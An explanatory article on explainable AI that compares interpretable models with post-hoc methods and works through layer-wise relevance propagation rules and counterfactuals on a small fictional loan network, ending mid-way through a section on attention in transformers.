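# Explaining AI decisions to the people they concern: layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations

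## Who needs a decision explained, and what two kinds of explanation tell them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that studies how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Much of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as when a bank's model scores a loan application, a hospital's model rates a scan, or an employment agency's model sorts job-seekers by their prospects. Two of its methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a neural network's output among its inputs, and counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Both work on trained models that were not designed to be understandable.

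### How a network arrives at a decision

A model takes in features, which are single inputs such as an income, a pixel or a word. A neural network passes them through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. The most common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer combines its inputs into one number, the score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay.

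A fictional loan network with three features and two neurons is enough to show all of this, and it is small enough to work through by hand. An applicant has an income of x1 = 3 and a debt of x2 = 2, both in units of 10,000 euros, and has spent x3 = 1 year in the job.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3) = ReLU(3 − 2 + 1) = 2

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2) = ReLU(−3 + 4) = 1

score = h1 − 3·h2 = 2 − 3 = −1

The lender approves loans at a score of 0 or above, so it refuses this one. The neuron h1 roughly measures financial room, and h2 becomes active when debt exceeds half of income. (Real networks usually also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. The example leaves it out.)

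Even here, nobody can look up the importance of income in the list of weights. For this applicant, an extra 1,000 euros of income raises the score by 0.4, because it raises h1 and also lowers h2. For someone with the same income and job but a debt of only 10,000 euros, h2 is already 0, so the same 1,000 euros adds only 0.1. The effect of a feature depends on which neurons are active, and n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive. With 300 neurons, that is more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and large networks have far more neurons. This is why *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes the path from input to output in complex models as practically impossible for people to understand, even with full knowledge of the weights.

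### Explaining a model afterwards, or choosing one that people can read

An explanation can be global, covering a whole model, or local, covering a single decision. The three formulas above are a complete global explanation of the loan network. The refused applicant wants a local explanation of why this application scored −1. Nobody can take in all the formulas of a large network, so a local explanation is often more realistic, and LRP and counterfactuals both provide one.

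Before any of this, a developer chooses between two approaches. One is to train whatever model predicts best and explain its outputs afterwards, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation. The other is to use a model simple enough to read directly. Lenders have long used scorecards and other simple algorithms of this second kind to evaluate applicants, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes. A scorecard gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up, so the points themselves show how each fact contributed to the total.

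In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin disputes the common belief that a complicated model must be more accurate, writing that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data are tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Readable models matched the black boxes, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize. Rudin conjectures that simple models can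 do this because a limited set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

Rudin's other main argument is that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may use different features. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have used race, since age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and could have produced the same pattern.

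This argument applies most strongly to the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that imitates the first. LRP involves no second model and calculates with the network's own weights. A counterfactual is a claim about the model that anyone with access can check by running the model again. Neither has to be false, then, but either can omit so much that it misleads, and Rudin objects to this too. One example compares two maps of the same photograph of a dog, meant to show which parts of the image a network used for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps are nearly identical, so the first does little to explain the label "Siberian husky". Rudin also argues that a loan applicant needs a counterfactual with the change that is easiest for that applicant, and the lender generally does not know whether the applicant would find it easier to save more or to get a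 better-paid job.

The first argument for post-hoc methods is that they can explain systems that already exist. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can rebuild a legacy model as a readable one after the fact. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, adds that a court looking into a past decision needs an account of the model that made it. The survey also cites a warning from other researchers that claims of a model being "inherently interpretable" need checking. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* provides some evidence for this warning, citing an experiment in two areas of public policy in which supposedly interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

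Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are roughly as accurate as the networks they came from. But in a later paper, *Position*, Rudin and co-authors (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) accept that no readable design is known for large language models and many others, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. They still prefer readable models where they are feasible.

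For consumer loans, Rudin's position is stronger on balance, and much of the industry already uses models that people can read. The Dutch banks that Kuiper and colleagues studied relied mainly on basic methods such as logistic regression, a weighted sum that a person can inspect, often with 10 to 15 variables. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), two interviewees said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes in decision-making. Practice is looser elsewhere. Another interviewee described a project in Asia in which black-box models used unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to an app, and the bank's credit card base grew by 40%. Nobody reported how a readable model would have done with the same data. A lender with only three features would have little reason to use the network above instead of a scorecard.

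### What people need to do with an explanation

Interview studies suggest that much of what people ask about AI systems is outside the scope of both methods. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at 10 organisations that build or use language models. Of these, 53% wanted to know about the design decisions behind a model, 47% wanted the system's rationale for an output, and only 20% mentioned explanations that trace an output to its inputs. What people want also depends on their task.

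Developers mainly use explanations to find faults, and data scientists often over-trust and misuse the tools, according to earlier research reviewed in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026). Of the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 20 named understanding patterns in data as a goal, 20 named enhancing trust, 18 named debugging, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output, was clearly the most popular family of methods. Yet eight respondents had either not checked whether their explanations were true to the model or had assumed that they were. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 language-technology specialists, who wanted explanations to be faithful and simple; 73% reported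 low satisfaction with the methods they had. Developers need accurate explanations more than polished ones, because an unfaithful explanation leads them to look for a bug in the wrong place.

Professional users, such as loan officers, doctors and fraud investigators, have to act on an output and justify it to someone else. In finance that can mean writing a note for the file or answering a regulator. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, one of whom had shown a business team some attribution plots and recalled that "the business would not understand it" because the team was used to regression coefficients. The features were instead sorted by hand into three verbal categories, according to whether their effect on the score was linear, inverse or complex. However, one Dutch bank in the study by Kuiper and colleagues withheld the details of a mortgage model from the employees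 who used it, to keep them from gaming it. Other users want facts that no analysis of the model could supply. A medical professional quoted in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted to know what other decision-makers were doing, to avoid working against them.

The people a decision affects are the hardest group to describe, because fewer researchers have asked them. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little or no knowledge of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each heard about either an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health-monitoring wristband, and could question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt it. Participants asked 69 questions about the system's context, such as why anyone wanted to introduce it and who was responsible, and 89 about how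 people would use it. One counsellor asked what options there were for correction. Participants asked the most questions, 187, about technical specifications, but many of these came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of sample questions. But people who heard about the employment algorithm asked, mostly unprompted, which facts about a person it considered and why.

The set-up probably shaped these results. Someone voting on a system has good reason to ask about its purpose, whereas someone who has just been refused a loan may care more about the refusal. Only six questions in the study concerned how the system would handle a particular case. The study is therefore evidence that laypeople want more than an explanation of one output, but it is weaker evidence of how much they want that explanation.

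Auditors and supervisors check whether a system meets a standard, and they want the widest range of information. Kuiper and colleagues gave two Dutch supervisory authorities and three banks a list of ten types of information, including the reasons for a particular outcome and the names of the people accountable. The supervisors considered all ten relevant. One of the banks, asked about consumer credit, thought only six would matter to a supervisor and left out the reasons for particular outcomes. The study was small, with 21 interviewees in one country, and the bank staff may simply have known the law less well.

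Auditors from outside a company often struggle to get the material they need. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners, who had plenty of tools for evaluating models but found it difficult to obtain sound data. How much access auditors should have is debated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets the minimum at being able to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) holds that access to the internals allows more reliable explanations. The level of access affects the choice of method, because LRP requires the weights and the output of every neuron, while an auditor can search for counterfactuals with queries alone.

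The formality that auditors require of an explanation may conflict with the simplicity that end users want, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). People also move between groups. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. A loan officer who has to defend a refusal to a customer, and later to an inspector, needs a different explanation for each.

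### What contributed, and what would have changed the outcome

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes software that explains automated decisions such as credit scoring. It distinguishes attribution methods, which show what affected a decision and by how much, from counterfactuals, which show what someone could do differently next time. *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction and covers both LRP and counterfactuals.

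For the loan network, LRP splits the score of −1 into three numbers, one each for income, debt and years in the job, which add up to −1. A developer can see from them which features pulled the score down and judge whether that makes sense. The applicant cannot work out from these numbers alone how much more income would be enough. A counterfactual for the same applicant is an income of 32,500 euros instead of 30,000, which brings the score to exactly 0 and secures the loan. The developer cannot see from this counterfactual how heavily debt weighed on the score. It is also only one of many, since paying off part of the debt would work too.

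Experts can use counterfactuals as well as attributions. Bennetot and colleagues produced counterfactuals for a model that estimates the probability of bipolar disorder. The model gave 0.28 for a patient aged 45 to 49. When the age was changed to 65 to 69 and the depression rating was lowered from 25 to 20.5, it gave 0.52. No patient can act on that, but a psychiatrist can ask whether a model should respond to age in this way.

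## Computing relevance scores step by step

LRP works backwards from the score, one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, whose features are pixels. One classifier in the paper was trained to recognise pictures that contain a polygon, using labels for whole pictures that did not mark where the polygon was. Even so, the relevance map was positive around polygons, slightly negative around circles and close to zero in empty areas. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network, but LRP could still be applied because its definition covers any model that computes its output in layers.

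### A set of constraints, not one formula

The definition has two parts. Each neuron splits its relevance into messages to the neurons that feed it, and these messages must add up to the relevance it had. A neuron's own relevance is then the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the score, so the total stays the same all the way down:

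score = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the features

This is conservation, and by itself it rules out very little. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) points out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would also conserve it. For the loan network from the first section, that would mean −1/3 for each feature, or −1 for income and nothing for debt. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious example, which divides the score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Every feature's relevance then has the same sign as the score, so for a refused applicant even a good income would count as a reason for refusal.

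They suggested that further constraints could narrow the choice of propagation rule, for instance by requiring that inputs contributing more to a neuron also receive more of that neuron's relevance. But they stated that different algorithms, with different results, can all qualify as LRP. The name LRP therefore does not identify a specific calculation unless the propagation rule is also stated.

### The basic rule, applied to the refused loan

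The simplest rule, often written LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network computed its score. If neuron i has activation a_i (its output, or the value of a feature) and the weight from i to k is w_ik, then i receives from k:

R(i←k) = a_i·w_ik / (sum of all contributions to k) × R_k

For the refused applicant, h1 was 2 and h2 was 1, so the score, h1 − 3·h2, was −1. The contribution of h1 to this score was 2, and that of h2 was −3.

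relevance of h1 = 2/(−1) × (−1) = 2

relevance of h2 = −3/(−1) × (−1) = −3

One layer down, income, debt and years contributed 3, −2 and 1 to h1. These add up to 2, which is also the relevance of h1, so each feature receives relevance equal to its contribution. Income contributed −3 to h2 and debt contributed 4, for a total of 1. Because h2 has a relevance of −3, each contribution is multiplied by −3, which gives 9 for income and −12 for debt.

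income = 3 + 9 = 12

debt = −2 − 12 = −14

years in the job = 1

The three numbers add up to −1, as conservation requires. The 9 is positive even though h2 has negative relevance, because income reduced h2 through its negative weight, and h2 lowers the score. Under the basic rule, the sign flips whenever an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total of the neuron it feeds.

### Why this equals gradient times input

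A feature's gradient is how much the score rises per unit increase in that feature. For this applicant, it is 4 for income, −7 for debt and 1 for years in the job. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs 3, 2 and 1 gives 12, −14 and 1, the same numbers as before. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just a Black Box* why the two methods give the same result here.

The path from income through h2 shows why. The relevance of h2 is its activation times its weight into the output, h2 × (−3). The basic rule multiplies this by income's contribution to h2, 3 × (−1), and divides by the total of all contributions to h2. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, that total equals the activation h2, so the two cancel, leaving 3 × (−1) × (−3) = 9, the feature multiplied by the weights along the path. Adding up all the paths from a feature gives the feature times its gradient, and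 in a deeper network the same cancellation happens at every layer. An inactive ReLU neuron receives no relevance and has a slope of zero, so the two methods agree there too.

The match does not hold for other kinds of neuron. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the rule in effect replaces each neuron's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. That ratio stays bounded for ReLU and for the S-shaped tanh function, which both output 0 for an input of 0. Sigmoid and softplus neurons output a positive number for an input of 0, so their ratio can become very large when the input is close to 0. In experiments with such neurons, Ancona and colleagues found that relevance was concentrated on a few features and the results were not meaningful.

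The match makes the basic rule easier to interpret, and also shows its weaknesses. A debt relevance of −14 means that the score would rise by 14 if the debt fell to zero and the gradient stayed at −7. But the gradient changes once the debt drops to 15,000 euros, because h2 switches off, so clearing the whole debt raises the score by only 5, from −1 to 4.

Relevance scores can also jump. An applicant with the same income and job but a debt of 15,000 euros, the point where h2 switches on, has a total score of 2.5. With one euro less debt, the relevances are 3 for income, −1.5 for debt and 1 for years. With one euro more, they are 12, −10.5 and 1, although the total has hardly changed. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured the effect on VGG-16, an image classifier. Random changes to the input with a standard deviation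 of 0.00001 altered the basic rule's relevance map by 1.5%, and the maps of the other rules they tested by 0.06% to 0.11%. A deep network has many neurons that might switch on or off near any given input, which helps explain why its basic-rule maps tend to look noisy.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The usual alternatives change how a neuron divides its relevance. The examples below apply them only to the step from the two neurons to the features. The output layer keeps the basic rule, so h1 still has a relevance of 2 and h2 has a relevance of −3.

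**Epsilon.** This rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

R(i←k) = a_i·w_ik / (total ± ε) × R_k

Bach and colleagues introduced ε because a total close to zero can make the shares extremely large. It has the most effect on neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, as those of h2 do at a debt of 15,000 euros, where ε removes the jump. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the relevance scores no longer match gradient times input when ε is not zero.

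**Gamma.** This rule enlarges the positive weights to make the scores more stable, so that cancelling contributions no longer leave a tiny denominator. It replaces w with w + γ·w⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and then applies the basic rule. With γ = 1, the positive weights double. The contributions to h1 become 6, −2 and 2, so its relevance of 2 divides into 2 for income, −0.67 for debt and 0.67 for years. The contributions to h2 become −3 and 8, so it sends 1.8 to income and −4.8 to debt. The total scores are 3.8 for income, −5.47 for debt and 0.67 for years.

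**Alpha-beta.** The third rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←k) = (α × share of the positive contributions − β × share of the negative contributions) × R_k

Conservation requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, which is called the z⁺-rule. Income then receives 1.5 and years 0.5 from h1, and debt receives all −3 from h2. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 as a setting that works for many networks and allows for evidence against a label. Part of its argument is that this setting makes "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but that is not evidence that the heatmaps are correct.

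The sign convention for β differs between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus and required α + β = 1, so a β of −1 in their notation is a β of 1 in later work. Their version also permits α = β = 1/2, which would give debt positive relevance from h1 even though it lowered that neuron's activation.

| Rule in the lower layer | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
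| Basic | 12 | −14 | 1 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 6.5 | −7.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.8 | −5.47 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −8 | 1 | −1 |
| Positive contributions only | 1.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 |

Under all five rules, debt counted against the applicant, and income and years in the job counted in favour. But the relevance of income ranges from 1.5 to 12 depending on the rule, and its size relative to years in the job changes too. Income has twelve times the relevance of years in the job under the basic rule, but three times as much when only positive contributions count. If a loan officer told the applicant that income had mattered twelve times as much as years in the job, that figure would depend on the choice of rule as much as on the model.

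*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification. Some rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

One possible justification is agreement with Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings LRP closer to Shapley values. The loan network is small enough to check this. If a missing feature counts as 0, the Shapley values are 6.83 for income, −8.67 for debt and 0.83 for years. The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 gives 7, −8.83 and 0.83, which is close. With γ = 1 the results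 are too small in size, but still closer than those of the basic rule. The best γ therefore lies between 0.25 and 1, but finding it requires computing the Shapley values first. That is impractical for a large network, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature.

LRP's main practical advantage is that it avoids such a search. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of which rule a developer picks or how many features there are. Ancona and colleagues note that methods that remove features and rerun the model can take hours for a single image.

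### Relevance that biases and epsilon absorb

The epsilon row in the table adds up to −0.17, not −1, because ε absorbs the remaining −0.83. With ε = 1, the denominator for h1 grows from 2 to 3, so h1 passes on only two thirds of its relevance, 1.33 out of 2. The denominator for h2 grows from 1 to 2, so h2 passes on half, −1.5 out of −3. In practice, people choose a much smaller ε. With ε = 0.01, the sum is −0.98, while a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

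This loss is partly intended, since ε removes the largest fraction of relevance from neurons whose inputs cancel most. But the features no longer account for the whole score, so an explanation that presents them as a full breakdown of the decision is inaccurate.

Biases, which the loan network leaves out, also absorb relevance, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states the conservation property for networks without biases. When a neuron has a bias b and a total z that includes it, the basic rule passes the fraction 1 − b/z of the neuron's relevance to its inputs. The rest stays with the bias. If b and z have opposite signs, the fraction exceeds 1 and the bias adds relevance.

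The effect can be drastic. Suppose that the lender recorded income as the difference from 30,000 euros, an ordinary way to prepare data. The network would make exactly the same decisions after adding a bias of 3 to h1 and −3 to h2:

h1 = ReLU(income − debt + years + 3) = ReLU(0 − 2 + 1 + 3) = 2

h2 = ReLU(−income + 2·debt − 3) = ReLU(0 + 4 − 3) = 1

The applicant's recorded income is now 0, so it contributes nothing to either neuron and its relevance falls from 12 to 0. The relevance of debt is still −14 and that of years is still 1, and the missing 12 is now assigned to the two biases. The applicant and the lender's decisions have not changed. The basic rule effectively compares each feature with zero, and in the new units an income of zero means 30,000 euros.

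Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute a bias's relevance over the neuron's inputs. This restores the sum, but it gives features relevance that does not come from their values, so reporting the bias as a separate item is more transparent. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the share of the output assigned to the biases differed between the rules they compared on VGG-16. For a credit model, whoever writes the explanation should at least know what a value of zero means for each feature.

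### Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of a root point

The rules so far come with no argument for why one way of dividing relevance is right. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* introduced deep Taylor decomposition as an attempt to derive them from the Taylor expansion, a standard mathematical tool.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes there. If the chosen point is a root, where the function equals zero, the approximation has one term per feature, and each term can serve as that feature's relevance:

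f(x) ≈ sum over features of (slope at the root) × (value of the feature − its value at the root)

For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The terms would then show which pixels led the classifier to detect a building. Finding such a root for a whole network is hard because the search is slow and can end at an image that looks identical to the original, in which case the differences explain nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time, because roots for single neurons are easy to calculate.

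For h1 in the loan network, a root is any fictional applicant for whom income − debt + years = 0. There are infinitely many. Three of them correspond to known rules:

| How to reach the root from (3, 2, 1) | Root: income, debt, years | Relevance from h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink only the features that raise h1 | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | 1.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Go to the nearest root | 2.33, 2.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
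| Set every feature to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 3, −2, 1 |

Shrinking the helpful features gives the positive-only rule, and setting all features to zero gives the basic rule. Using the nearest root gives the w²-rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Each row adds up to 2, the relevance of h1, so conservation does not help to choose between the rules. The w²-rule gives debt positive relevance from a neuron even though debt lowered that neuron's activation.

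*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* bases the choice of rule on the values the inputs can take. It prescribes the w²-rule for inputs that can be any number, the positive-only rule for inputs that cannot be negative, and a third rule for pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum. Income, debt and years in the job cannot be negative, so the positive-only rule applies and gives them 1.5, −3 and 0.5. But if the lender subtracts the average from each feature, values below average become negative, so the w²-rule applies and gives 0.07, −1.73 and 0.67. Years in the job then has about ten times the relevance of income, instead of a third as much.

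The theory also applies to fewer cases than the rules do. It assumes that the total to divide is positive, that biases are zero or negative, and that each hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive, roughly constant factor. Under these conditions, it guarantees a relevance map that conserves the score and contains no negative values. The refused application does not meet these conditions. Its score is −1, which cannot be a sum of non-negative parts, and the factor for h2 is −3. The positive-only rule still produces numbers for this applicant, but the theory does not justify them.

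Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that if the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, the method it was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the relevance scores also depend on how the root points move. The theory barely restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

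Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots implied by the rules are valid. The expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the gradient is the same at both points and everywhere between them. In the loan network, the roots in the table lie at the edge of the region where both neurons are active. Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten neurons, fed it 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root. Every rule they tested produced some roots with a different gradient, and for the gamma rule with γ = 1 only 38.7% matched. The network was untrained, with random weights, so the percentage is weak evidence about networks in use. The result is still enough to refute a general guarantee, which was their aim. They expect deeper networks to do worse because these have far more regions.

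The rules are still usable after this criticism, but the theory gives much less reason to trust them. Sixt and Landgraf quote later advice from LRP's developers to ask the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That is reasonable advice about presentation, but it cannot determine whether the relevance score for income should be 12 or 1.5.

Deep Taylor decomposition justified only the positive-only case of the alpha-beta rule, but two papers from 2026 cover more. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the whole alpha-beta family, for ReLU networks, from a game in which two players move backwards through the network and choose at each neuron which input to visit next. Gibaru and Nyiri derive the basic, positive-only and alpha-beta rules from a single optimisation problem. Its solution is the flow of relevance that conserves the score and stays as close as possible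 to a reference flow, and each rule corresponds to a different reference. This account is cleaner than the one based on root points, because conservation is an explicit constraint and the results do not depend on an approximation that may fail. Someone still has to choose the reference, as they had to choose the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. Neither 2026 derivation shows which row of the table the lender should give the applicant, so the choice of rule has to be justified by testing its scores against the model.

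## Applying relevance propagation to large image and language models

A large network can have thousands of outputs and many kinds of layer, whereas the loan network has one output and one kind of neuron. A developer who applies LRP to a large network therefore has to choose which output to explain, which propagation rule to use in each layer, and which software to use.

### Which output to explain

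An image classifier calculates a score for each of its classes, and a language model calculates one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. LRP starts from one of these scores, and starting from a different one can produce a different relevance map.

A relevance map of one score explains why that score is high, but not why the model preferred it to another. Suppose a lender asks a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse", and the model scores them 5 and 7. If the greeting in the applicant's letter contributes 3 to both scores, it looks important in both maps, although it had no effect on the choice. LRP can instead explain the difference of 2 by starting with a relevance of 7 at "refuse" and −5 at "approve". If the same rules are used throughout, the result equals the "refuse" map minus the "approve" map, so the greeting's contributions cancel. Arras, Puri and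 colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explained such differences between the singular and plural forms of a verb. For a refused applicant, it is usually better to explain the difference, because the decision was between two answers.

For answers of several tokens, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds up the relevance maps of the individual tokens. It starts from scores rather than probabilities because, when a model is almost certain of an answer, the probability barely responds to small changes in the scores. The paper's rule for converting scores into probabilities would then assign almost no relevance to anything.

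### Why image networks need more than one rule

Early users of LRP applied a single rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows the drawbacks of this approach using a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network was VGG-16, in which convolutional layers detect local patterns and a few fully connected layers combine them into class scores. The basic rule gave noisy maps, as it tends to in deep networks. The alpha-beta rule gave smooth maps, but they highlighted much the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog".

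For example, suppose that three neurons respond to fur, whiskers and a snout, with activations of 4, 2 and 2. The cat score is fur + whiskers − snout, and the dog score is fur − whiskers + snout, so both are 4.

| Rule and class | Fur | Whiskers | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, cat | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Basic, dog | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Positive contributions only, cat | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Positive contributions only, dog | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |

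The basic rule treats whiskers as evidence for the cat class and against the dog class. The positive-only rule drops the evidence against each class, which is much of what distinguishes the two, so the fur that cats and dogs share dominates both relevance maps.

A composite assigns different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested one that uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where evidence for and against a class has to stay separate. It uses the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, where the basic rule would add most of its noise. Some versions use a "flat" rule in the first layer to divide relevance evenly among a neuron's inputs.

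To compare these options, they measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For ImageNet photographs in which the box covered at most a quarter of the picture, the share was 39.7% for the best composite, 33.2% for the better alpha-beta setting and 23.6% for the basic rule. Spreading relevance evenly over the picture would give 12.8%. On Pascal VOC, whose pictures often show several kinds of object, the best composite reached 30.7%, but the same alpha-beta setting scored 20.5%, below the basic rule's 23.6%. Averaged over ImageNet objects of all sizes, the best composite was barely ahead of alpha-beta alone, at 71.4% against 70.6%, and the other three composites scored lower than alpha-beta.

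This measure assumes that the network relies on the object. The team tested this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the score more. The network may still use the background to some extent, and a map that correctly showed this would rate lower on this measure.

The flat rule also affects how detailed a map looks. Fine detail stays visible when the rule is applied only in the first layer, but applying it throughout the convolutional layers produces a coarse blob around the object. A viewer could easily mistake this change in detail for a difference in what the network responded to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that composites are empirically more faithful than any single rule, but that custom rules can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

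Newer image networks need further adjustments. Many have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If both numbers are negative, the positive-only rule can't pass relevance to either. Gibaru and Nyiri tested this rule on 200 photographs with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent classifier than VGG-16. The rule lost a median of 45% of the score at such points, while a version with a fallback for this case lost none. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) describes a composite for a weather model that shifts its grid between layers. The software has to undo each shift exactly, or the relevance ends up in the wrong place on the map.

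### What attention adds to the problem

Most language models and many image models are transformers. They represent each token, or each patch of an image, as a list of numbers, and exchange information between tokens through attention. An attention layer calculates three further lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a match score. A function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values:

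A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

O = A·V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. The rules for ordinary neurons assume that the weights multiplying the inputs are fixed. Three steps in a transformer do not fit this assumption.

Both factors in the product A·V depend on the input. If the loan network had a neuron that multiplied income by debt, its output would be 3 × 2 = 6. Gradient times input would give 6 to income and 6 to debt, so the total relevance would be 12, twice the output.

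**Softmax.** Even when all match scores are 0, softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from its inputs, as with a neuron that has a bias.

**Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale their numbers to a standard size, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For the applicant's features 3, 2 and 1, this gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Doubling all three features gives the same result. Gradient times input in effect measures what happens when all inputs grow in proportion, so its total here is almost 0. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that the share of relevance that survives normalisation is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

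### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues solved these problems by treating some quantities as constants while relevance flows backwards. Their method is known as CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It takes the attention weights from the forward calculation and uses them as if they were ordinary fixed weights. If p_ij is the weight that output j gives to token i, then:

R(x_i) = sum over j of [x_i·p_ij / (sum over all tokens k of x_k·p_kj)] × R(y_j)

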